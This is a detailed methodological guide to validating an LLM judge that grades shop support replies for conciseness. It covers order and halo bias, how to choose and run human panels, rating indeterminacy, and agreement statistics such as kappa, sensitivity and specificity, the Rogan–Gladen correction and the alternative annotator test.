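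The full procedure reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65% compared with judging the four qualities without the analyses or the "Equal" option. For GPT-5-mini with the summaries first, for example, disagreement fell from 50% to 28%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because judging each quality separately had often increased disagreement. Compared with the simple forced choice, the full procedure reduced disagreement in seven of the eight settings and increased it from 28% to 36% in the other.

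Much of the improvement came from ties. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and chose a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. Ties may be correct for summaries this similar, but we can't tell without human ratings. Someone using this procedure to choose between two drafts could learn only that the judge can't separate them.

Median disagreement was also much higher for informativeness (43%) than for fluency (4%). To assess informativeness, the judge has to decide which facts matter. Conciseness requires a similar decision about what the customer needs, so disagreement about it may be closer to 43% than to 4%.

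A simpler rule is to run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts differ, but this can discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, Soumik found that the rule lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 percentage points. The shop could instead have a person review the pairs with differing verdicts. Pointwise grading avoids the problem because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

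### When one quality affects the grade for another

A judge may react correctly to padding and still mark a reply as wordy because it is rude or contains a mistake. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google, in its guidance for developers, warns of this halo effect and recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, much as Anthropic does. There is little direct evidence of the effect. Grades for different qualities moved together in *LLM Judges as Raters*, but those grades may be correct if good writers tend to be good at several things.

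Experiments that change one feature of a text are more informative. Lukassen and colleagues had the clearer of two correct answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, keeping the conclusion and the approximate length. The five judges from 2026 chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often than before the rewrite. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly favoured an answer with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, the four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time.

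Both experiments asked for an overall verdict, which tone and layout may legitimately affect. One of the angry answers includes the question "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many people would mark that answer down too. Lukassen and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewrites may have made the answers less clear. The results give reason to suspect that tone could affect a conciseness grade, but they don't establish that it does.

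Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, come closer, because their judges assessed a single quality, whether short programs were correct. The researchers changed the programs in ways that did not affect how they ran. Adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs made GPT-4o approve more of the correct ones (92% instead of 85%) but reject fewer of the faulty ones (51% instead of 63%).

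In one of the changes, the researchers padded each program with a function it never used. GPT-4o became stricter with Python programs, approving 78% of the correct ones instead of 85%. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, rejecting 57% of the faulty ones instead of 64%. So padding can raise or lower a grade for correctness, depending on the judge. These models are old, though, and correctness is a very different quality from conciseness.

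The shop can run the same kind of experiment on its own judge. It starts with the reply "Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box", which has the best possible grade for conciseness, and changes something else while keeping all 12 words' worth of length:

- **A mistake:** "Yes, you can return them within 60 days, in their original box."
- **A ruder tone:** "Yes. But 30 days only, and no original box means no refund."

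Neither version contains anything the customer doesn't need, so the conciseness grade should stay at 0. The developer can check for the opposite effect by making the filler in a padded reply friendlier but no longer, which shouldn't improve the grade.

If the grades change, the judge's list of unneeded words may show why. A judge that lists "60 days" as unneeded is grading accuracy. The developer can then tell the judge to ignore mistakes and tone, or try another model, and rerun the tests on different replies.

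## Collecting human judgements to compare with

A judge that passes the tests for length may still be wrong about what customers need. To check, the shop has a panel of people grade some of the same replies and compares their grades with the judge's.

Many researchers skip this step. Yang and colleagues analysed papers on text generation and found that 37% of those that used a model judge checked it against people. Another 179 papers had grades from both people and a judge but didn't compare them, although in about three-quarters of these the two had graded at least one quality in common. The 37% is approximate, because a language model did the counting and human readers agreed with it on 89% of a sample of papers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite the same analysis as showing that under 8% of studies with a model judge make this check, but that figure is a share of all the papers on text generation,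 most of which used no judge.

For the shop, the procedure might be:

1. Choose people who stand for the intended readers, and write down who they are.
2. Show them what the judge sees: the customer's email, the returns policy, the reply and the frozen wording of the criterion.
3. Hide the judge's grade and the other people's grades, and shuffle the replies.
4. Have at least three people grade each reply, working alone.
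5. Let them mark every grade they find acceptable if the criterion leaves room for more than one.
6. Save each person's grades separately.

### Choosing the panel

The replies are for customers, so the shop's recent customers are a natural panel. They know which sentences they would have skipped. The support team knows the rules better, but it has read thousands of these replies and may find things obvious that a customer needs to be told.

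A judge can look good or useless depending on which panel of people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the same judge's scores with those of two panels. The data came from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which 16 systems each summarised 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

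Narayanan used six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 as judges, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Narayanan calculated each rating by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, rather than having the model write out a rating. The table gives correlations for the largest judge.

| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
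|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would have thought this judge fairly good after asking only the experts, but would have rejected it after asking only the crowdworkers. From the smallest judge model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip along the way, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

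The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't answering at random. But which system wrote a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Which article was summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, against about 6% expected by chance. A similar panel at the shop would give grades that depended a little on whether the customer had asked about headphones or a kettle, and hardly at all on which instructions the model had followed. Even if the panel's members agreed closely, their grades couldn't help the shop choose between two sets of instructions.

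Some of the examples in Fabbri's paper suggest that the experts may have been right. One text ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news". The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance, while the crowdworkers gave it 4.4.

The correlations alone don't show which panel judged quality better. Both panels were reliable, but reliable ratings can still be wrong. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems, but so did the length of the summaries, which would be a poor measure of quality. The judge may have agreed with the experts because they shared a bias. The panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see their colleagues' scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Narayanan warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers do bad work, and doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

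The crowd's ratings are also odd because their average was highly reliable, at about 0.83 out of 1, yet the article and the system together explained less than a fifth of its variation. The crowdworkers must therefore have agreed mostly about individual summaries, but what they agreed on was almost unrelated to how the experts or the judge rated those summaries. One possible explanation is that a clerical error attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article. This would remove the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts and the judge without affecting their agreement with one another.

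There is no direct evidence of such an error. Fabbri and colleagues also found a correlation close to 0 between the panels, so any such error would have to be in the original data. Narayanan checked that the copy of the data reproduced the published figures for agreement within each panel, but such a mix-up wouldn't have changed those figures.

The study is also limited to one dataset and one family of models, now old, with one prompt for each quality, and it didn't include conciseness. Narayanan looked at 13 collections of human ratings and found that only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual texts. Machine translation has a precedent, though. According to Narayanan, a 2021 study found that professional translators and crowdworkers, who also used different grading methods, ranked translation systems quite differently.

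The shop could have customers and support staff grade the same 30 replies. If the two groups disagree, the developer should look at the judge's grades only after deciding which group the judge ought to match. Otherwise, it will be hard not to favor the group that agrees more with the judge.

### What the graders see

Disagreements between the panel and the judge are hard to interpret if the two work from different material, as they did in the test of ConCISE. Narayanan gave the judges rewritten criteria, and acknowledges that using the annotators' own instructions would have made the test stricter.

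The panel should also use the same form of grading as the judge. If the shop's judge grades one reply at a time, the panel should too, because comparing two replies shows only which is better and doesn't give either a grade. Comparing pairs can be quicker, though. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys took less than half as long to compare legal documents as to score them against a rubric.

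Grades are hidden because people may move towards a grade they have seen. In SummEval, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's scores. Perhaps they noticed faults they had missed, or didn't want to stand out. Either way, their second-round ratings were not independent.

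Showing people a judge's grade carries a similar risk, although this test didn't examine that. If the support team sees that the judge gave a reply a 2, its own grades may drift towards 2, and the judge will look better than it is. The graders can discuss their disagreements after they finish, as long as the developer keeps the original grades.

### How many people, and which replies

One grader per reply is rarely enough. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how consistently people rated responses by preference. For written responses, a single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24. Averaging the ratings of three or four people gave moderate reliability, and averaging about nine raised it to 0.74. A narrow criterion with rules for borderline cases should need fewer people than a question about overall preference, so the shop could reasonably start with three.

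The choice of replies matters too, because people can look unreliable when the texts they grade are very similar. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the study of European Court of Human Rights cases, is an example. GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of 22 cases under three prompts. Three senior law students read the court's own reasoning and rated 60 of the assessments from 1 to 5, and three model judges followed the same instructions. The students rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was and how concise the whole assessment was, which the study defines as being free of irrelevant information.

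| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the students (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Agreement among the judges (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Each judge's correlation with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Students' ratings within one point of each other | 87% | 91% |

The researchers concluded from the comprehensiveness results that the judges shared a pattern of their own. The conciseness results don't support that conclusion, because the judges agreed no better than the students did. They differed in severity, with Claude Opus 4.7 averaging 0.54 points below the students and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.44 above.

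The students' alphas are very low despite their agreement rates of 87% and 91%. Most of their ratings were 4 or 5, so they would often have been within a point of each other by chance, which alpha corrects for. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence that the students agreed. The low alphas are also weak evidence that the students couldn't tell good assessments from bad ones, because they saw few bad ones.

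Students and judges did rank the three prompts in the same order for conciseness. The best prompt averaged 4.38 from the students and 4.49 from the judges. A judge can apparently help choose between prompts even when its grades for individual answers are close to useless, at least when the prompts differ enough.

If nearly all of the shop's replies are concise, a random sample will contain too few padded ones to test whether the judge and the panel can recognise padding at all. The developer can add a second batch with plenty of padded replies and report its results separately, because only the random batch represents everyday use.

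### When two verdicts are both defensible

Suppose the customer who asked only whether she could return her headphones gets this reply: "Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box. You can drop the parcel off at any post office." The shop's rules count information about a later step as unneeded unless she asked about that step or must do something for it to happen. She didn't ask about posting the parcel, but she will have to post it. People could reasonably disagree about whether the reply is concise or padded, and a single careful person might accept both verdicts.

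Sometimes a person thinks more than one verdict on the same item is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each person has one answer in mind. Most validation studies force people to choose one verdict, which can make the worse of two judge models look like the better one.

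Suppose the shop has 100 replies, of which 60 are clearly concise, 20 are clearly padded and 20 resemble the one about the post office. When people have to choose, they give the last 20 the benefit of the doubt and call them concise.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly concise replies | Calls all 60 concise | Calls all 60 concise |
| 20 clearly padded replies | Calls 15 padded | Calls all 20 padded |
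| 20 replies that could be either | Calls all 20 concise | Calls all 20 padded |
| Matches people's forced choice | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Gives a verdict people accept | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

When people must choose a single verdict, judge A scores much higher than judge B, but only because A breaks ties the way people do. B scores higher when people can mark every verdict they would accept, because A misses a quarter of the clearly padded replies and B makes no indefensible mistakes.

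Forced choices also lose information that nobody can recover later. Suppose ten people grade the reply about the post office. Four accept only "concise", two accept only "padded" and four accept either. If the last four choose "concise" when they have to pick, the vote is eight to two, the same as if eight people had ruled out "padded", though six of the ten would accept that label. A shop that wants to hold back any reply that at least half of its readers could reasonably call padded should hold back this one, but it would send the reply if it relied on the forced votes.

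Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They found that selecting a judge by forced choices, where people and judges must each pick a single answer, could give a result up to 31% worse than their own method, where they mark every reasonable answer. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first when the measure allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

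The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody had asked the people in these datasets to mark every answer they would accept. The researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, so they calculated results for a range of values based on how the judges behaved. The 31% is the worst case. The basic problem doesn't depend on these assumptions, as the example with judges A and B illustrates.

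Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the indeterminacy where possible by adding a "Maybe" option with a clear definition. For the shop, this could be "Choose Maybe if both 'concise' and 'padded' are reasonable." Without the definition, some people would choose "Maybe" whenever they felt unsure. "Maybe" also differs from the judge's "Unknown", which is for missing information. If the shop already has many forced choices, it can ask people to grade about 100 replies with and without "Maybe", then use these to estimate how often people would have chosen "Maybe" on the rest. In the researchers' calculations, this worked almost as well as having full data.

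Alternatively, the shop's owner could decide that directions to the post office count as needed. That is simpler if the same question keeps coming up, but it changes the criterion, so the developer would have to label a new batch.

On the shop's scale from 0 to 4, the reply deserves a 0 if the second sentence is needed and a 2 if it isn't. If one person gives it a 0 and another a 2, the average is 1, which means a few unneeded words but no unneeded sentence, and neither person thinks that. The individual grades show the developer that the graders disagree about one sentence, so the developer can ask them which.

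Many public datasets leave out the ratings needed to measure how much graders disagreed. According to Narayanan, one widely available copy of SummEval contains only averages, so nobody could use it to discover that the two panels disagreed. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which collect ratings of assistants' replies, keep only the three most similar of up to five ratings, which makes the graders look more consistent than they were.

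### Do people prefer longer text too?

Human raters may have the same fault that the developer has just tested the judge for. If they also reward padding, the scores of a judge that rewards it will closely match theirs.

There is little evidence on how strongly people favour longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed a set of human preferences in which the chosen responses were slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, but length alone couldn't separate the two groups.

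SummEval's experts showed little preference for longer summaries. Systems that wrote longer summaries got only slightly higher ratings for relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.16, and no higher ratings for coherence. Systems that repeated more pairs of words got lower ratings for both, with correlations of −0.46 for relevance and −0.38 for coherence. These figures are rough because there were only 16 systems, but the experts seem to have disliked repetition more than they liked length. The crowdworkers' ratings had almost no relationship with length, but this is weak evidence if their ratings belong to other summaries.

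That leaves no useful comparison between experts and other people, so it is unclear whether expertise makes people less sensitive to length. It is equally unclear whether careful reading does. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, people who listened to responses were less sensitive to length than people who read them. This might be because a reader can skim a long answer and be impressed by its size, while a listener has to hear every word. But the study compared speech with text, and listeners may differ from careful readers in other ways.

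The shop can test its panel with the same edits it used on the judge. The developer adds a sentence of filler to each of ten replies and mixes both versions into the batch, so that no one grades the two versions of a reply close together. On the shop's scale, the extra sentence should turn a 0 into a 2 and make any other grade one point worse, unless the original already had the worst grade. If a grader's marks stay the same or improve, the developer should go through the criterion with that person again before using any of the labels. If this happens with most of the panel, the criterion's wording is probably at fault.

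## Measuring agreement between judge and people

Suppose the panel and the judge have each graded the same 200 randomly chosen replies as either fine or too long, using the same criterion. When panel members disagree, the majority verdict counts. To "flag" a reply is to call it too long.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel calls it too long | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Panel calls it fine | 10 | 150 | 160 |
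| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The judge and the panel agree on 20 + 150 = 170 of the 200 replies, or 85%. The panel passed 160 replies, so a judge that passed every reply would still agree with it 80% of the time.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what we would expect if the judge had scattered its 30 flags at random. The panel calls 20% of the replies too long and the judge flags 15%, so both would flag 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of them. Both would pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and

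kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48

The judge made up about half the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on what share of the replies are padded. Suppose the same judge, making mistakes at the same rates, grades a batch in which only 5% of the replies are padded. Raw agreement rises to 92%, but kappa falls to 0.33. The kappas of two judges are therefore comparable only if both graded the same replies. Narayanan found that the choice of panel matters too.

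### Which mistakes the judge makes

A single number for agreement doesn't distinguish missed padding from false alarms. Two other numbers do:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of padded replies that the judge flags: 20 / 40 = 0.50.
- **Specificity** is the share of fine replies that it passes: 150 / 160 = 0.9375.

So the judge finds only half the faults. If the shop used it to hold back padded replies, the other half would still reach customers. But 20 of its 30 flags are correct, so a person who reviewed the flagged replies would waste only a third of their effort.

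The estimate of sensitivity is also rough, because it comes from 40 replies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%, so the judge may be finding anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the padded replies. To narrow the interval to 10 percentage points either way, the panel would need to find almost 100 padded replies, which means grading nearly 500 randomly chosen replies.

An extra batch with many padded replies would save effort, but the developer shouldn't use the judge's flags to choose it. That would fill the batch with padding the judge can find, making the judge's sensitivity look higher than it is.

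### Correcting the flag rate

Suppose the shop changes its model's instructions, and the judge flags 22% of the new replies. The true share of padded replies is probably higher, because the judge misses so many. If its error rates are still the same, the developer can estimate the true rate:

estimated true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.22 + 0.9375 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.9375 − 1) = 0.1575 / 0.4375 = 36%

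We can check this by working forwards. Of 1,000 new replies, 360 would be padded, and the judge would flag half of them, or 180. It would also flag 6.25% of the 640 fine replies, or 40. That makes 220 flags, or 22% of all replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by solving this equation for the true rate.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and has long been used with medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the small number of human labels. For the shop's 1,000 new replies, this interval runs from about 22% to 52%. Having the judge grade a million replies would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from measuring sensitivity on only 40 padded replies.

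If the panel graded 200 of the new replies itself and found 36% of them padded, the interval would be only about 30% to 43%. For a single batch, the shop would therefore get a narrower interval by skipping this judge and having the panel label new replies. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using for a given number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the outputs are faulty, and about 89% when a fifth are. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and none met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

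The judge is more useful if the shop can reuse its 200 labels for many later batches, but this works only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new replies. The share of padded replies may change, but the judge must still catch half of them and wrongly flag 6.25% of the rest.

That could easily fail. Suppose the new instructions replace "Great question!" with a subtler kind of padding, and the judge now catches only 30% of padded replies instead of 50%. If 36% of the replies are padded, it will flag 14.8%, and the formula will give an estimate of 20%. The developer would conclude that padding hadn't changed since the first batch, even though it had nearly doubled. Lee and colleagues list response length among the things that may influence a judge's verdicts, and a developer working on conciseness is trying to change that length.

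*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to compare two models. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small denominator magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. For the shop's judge the denominator is 0.44, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes 2.3 points in the estimate.

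In Fiedler's test with biology questions, one judge had a denominator of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. With differences like these, a corrected comparison could show the wrong model ahead with high statistical confidence. In a simulation where one model was 5 points better, a large enough difference between the judge's error rates on the two models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. The shop should therefore have the panel grade some replies from each set of instructions before comparing the sets.

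If the panel does that, the developer can also use a simpler correction, which adds the average difference between the panel's and the judge's verdicts to the judge's flag rate. A refined version of this method held up better in Fiedler's simulations. The developer shouldn't use the method with old labels when the share of padded replies has changed. In the first batch, the panel's rate was 5 points above the judge's, so the method would correct a flag rate of 22% to 27%. If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the true rate would be 36%.

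*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula with a better judge. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and they list the assumption that the rates stay constant as a limitation.

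The formula can also give impossible answers. If the shop's judge flagged only 4% of a batch, the estimated true rate would be −5%, because the judge should raise more false alarms than that even if every reply were fine. This could happen by chance in a small batch, but in a large one it means that the error rates have changed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that found about a fifth of the kinds of fault people found, and flagged nothing at all in one batch. The paper concludes that a flag rate of zero can't put an upper limit on the true rate without human labels. That is correct if the judge's sensitivity on that batch is unknown. If the judge caught a fifth of the faulty outputs, a large batch with no flags would contain very few faulty outputs.

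### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues measured raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges, as part of a study with about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. MT-Bench contains people's preferences, JudgeBench mostly tests whether the judge can find the correct answer to a hard question, and RewardBench has pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer. These are some of the results:

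| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa (rank) | JudgeBench, kappa (rank) | RewardBench, kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can account for only part of this gap. They put chance agreement at about a third, since the possible verdicts are A, B and a tie. Correcting a raw agreement of 85% for that gives a kappa of 0.78, well above the reported 0.48.

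The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same benchmark, including ties lowered agreement from 85% to 66%. Correcting 66% for chance gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly what Norman's team found for a typical judge. A figure like "85% agreement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases were left out and how much agreement chance would produce.

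The judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. The largest shift was 15 places, for Llama 3.3 70B, according to the paper's text and table of ranks, though its abstract gives 14. Some of this instability is unimportant, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But on JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.84, a large difference that barely shows on MT-Bench. None of the benchmarks measures conciseness, so the shop can't use these rankings to choose its judge.

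Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the only highly repeatable judges in the study with severe order bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 on repeated calls, but changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 22% on JudgeBench when the answers swapped places.

### Graded scores

If the judge and the panel use the shop's scale from 0 to 4, plain kappa treats scores of 2 and 3 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 0 and 4. Weighted kappa penalizes small differences less than large ones. Many researchers report a correlation instead, which measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

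Scores can correlate highly without matching. Suppose the panel gives four replies 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, but the judge and the panel never give a reply the same score. If the shop sends only replies that score 0 or 1, it would send two of the four using the panel's scores and one using the judge's. The judge would still be good enough for comparing two sets of instructions, as long as it was equally harsh on both.

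In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 judges and three experts scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. For 36 of the judges, the correlation with the experts' average was at least 0.80. Only 27 of these also passed a second test, which required a judge's kappa with the experts to be close to or higher than the experts' kappa with one another. Kappa among the experts averaged 0.80, far higher than the shop should expect, because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than deciding what a customer needs.

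Noise in people's grades also limits how high a correlation can go. If their errors are random, the highest expected correlation, even for a perfect judge, is the square root of the grades' reliability. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports a reliability of 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for the average of nine. The highest expected correlation would be about 0.49 with the single rater's grades and 0.86 with the average, so a correlation of 0.45 would be excellent against one rater but poor against the average of nine.

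Raw agreement has a similar ceiling. If the panel's verdict is wrong on a random tenth of the replies, a judge that is always right will agree with it 90% of the time. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that we can't tell whether a score is good or poor without knowing the ceiling for the task. A judge that shares the panel's errors can exceed the ceiling, so a very high correlation isn't always a good sign.

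### Replies on which people disagree

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that comparing how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another can be misleading when people are unsure about many of the items. The two figures may be similar, which makes the judge look as good as a person even if it isn't.

Suppose two people label 100 replies as either fine or too long and disagree on every one, which makes their agreement 0%. A judge that picks between the two labels at random will match each person about half the time, so it will appear to agree with people much better than they agree with each other.

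Elangovan and colleagues grouped items by how much people agreed on them. In one of their datasets, five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each pair of sentences 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each group.

| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with people's majority |
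|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the judge seems slightly better than a person. But when all five people gave the same answer, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time. The right answer is clearest on these items, so most of those disagreements are probably the judge's mistakes.

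Part of the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 comes from selecting only items on which people agreed perfectly. The comparison over all items favours the judge, because it compares individual people with one another but compares the judge's most common answer with the people's majority, and majorities are less noisy than individuals.

The pattern was similar for ratings of summaries, which are closer to the shop's task. For relevance, Mistral Large's agreement with the median rating of three experts was 0.38, almost the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.40). Even on summaries where all three experts gave the same rating, the judge's agreement with them was only 0.43.

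Elangovan and colleagues also recommend plotting the judge's scores beside people's, which can show differences that a correlation doesn't. For example, Mistral Large never gave a summary the lowest score for coherence and hardly ever gave the highest, though the experts' median was the highest score for about a quarter of the summaries.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement. The researchers studied how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer, and used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The judge classified each response in four ways, such as whether the chatbot kept its original claim and whether it deferred to an outside expert. One human expert labelled 320 responses, and a second independently labelled 100 of them.

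| | Judge with first expert (kappa) | Two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| All four classifications | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Whether the chatbot kept its claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The researchers take the similar figures in the second row as a sign that the distinction is hard for people as well as for the judge. That is reasonable, because the experts had to choose among four options, such as softening a claim and dropping it. But the two kappas don't show that the judge often differed from the experts even when the two experts agreed with each other. On those responses, the judge gave the same answer as the experts only 45% of the time, which rose to 85% when the researchers merged the four options into two. The judge could apparently tell whether a chatbot had roughly kept its claim, but made the finer distinctions differently from the experts.

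The shop can do the same with its 20 missed replies. If the panel was split on most of them, the judge is failing on replies that people also disagree about. If the panel was unanimous, the judge is missing obvious padding, and the developer should work on the prompt or try another model.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures settles whether the shop can use the judge instead of recruiting more people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for that decision. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works like this:

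1. Leave out one person, say Ana, and keep the grades of the others.
2. For each reply, check whether the judge's grade or Ana's is closer to the others' grades. A tie counts for both.
3. Work out how often the judge did at least as well as Ana, and how often she did at least as well as the judge.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because people cost more than a judge. The researchers suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
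5. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's figure is clearly higher than Ana's reduced figure. If it is, the judge wins against Ana.
6. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and Ana tie on 80 of 100 replies, Ana does better on 12, and the judge does better on 8. The judge then does at least as well as Ana on 88% of replies, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 92%. With an allowance of 0.15, the judge's figure has to be clearly above 77%. It is, so the judge wins. With an allowance of 0.1, the figure has to be clearly above 82%, and 88% is not far enough above that to rule out chance, so the judge loses. Because the allowance can change the result, the developer should choose it, and write down the reason, before seeing the results.

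Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Results often varied within a dataset. For example, models rating images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

A judge that passes is an acceptable substitute for one more person of the same kind, on the same task, at the stated allowance. It may still be worse than the whole panel, whose majority is usually more reliable than any one member. It may also be inaccurate, because the test treats the other people's grades as the standard. A judge can easily beat one member of a careless panel, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the people agreed with one another.

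The test has a more serious problem when faults are rare. Suppose only 10 of 100 replies are padded, and three experts agree on all of them. A judge that labels every reply concise will tie with each expert on 90 replies and lose on 10. The judge scores 90%, while each expert scores 100%, which the allowance of 0.2 reduces to 80%. The judge therefore beats all three experts and passes the test, even though it found none of the padded replies.

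Similarly, in the study, Mistral 7B passed the test for judging whether summaries were consistent with their articles, and did much better than stronger models. The experts had given the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model that gave it about as often. But across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer grades when one grade is so common. The shop should do this and also report sensitivity.

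The test also works best if each person grades at least 30 replies, which may be more than a customer wants to grade. Omar and colleagues designed a version in which different people can grade different replies. It repeatedly draws a sample of replies with three human grades each, replaces one of the three with the judge's grade, and measures how alpha changes. By default, it allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to rise by up to a tenth, so if people's alpha is 0.60, it can fall to 0.56.

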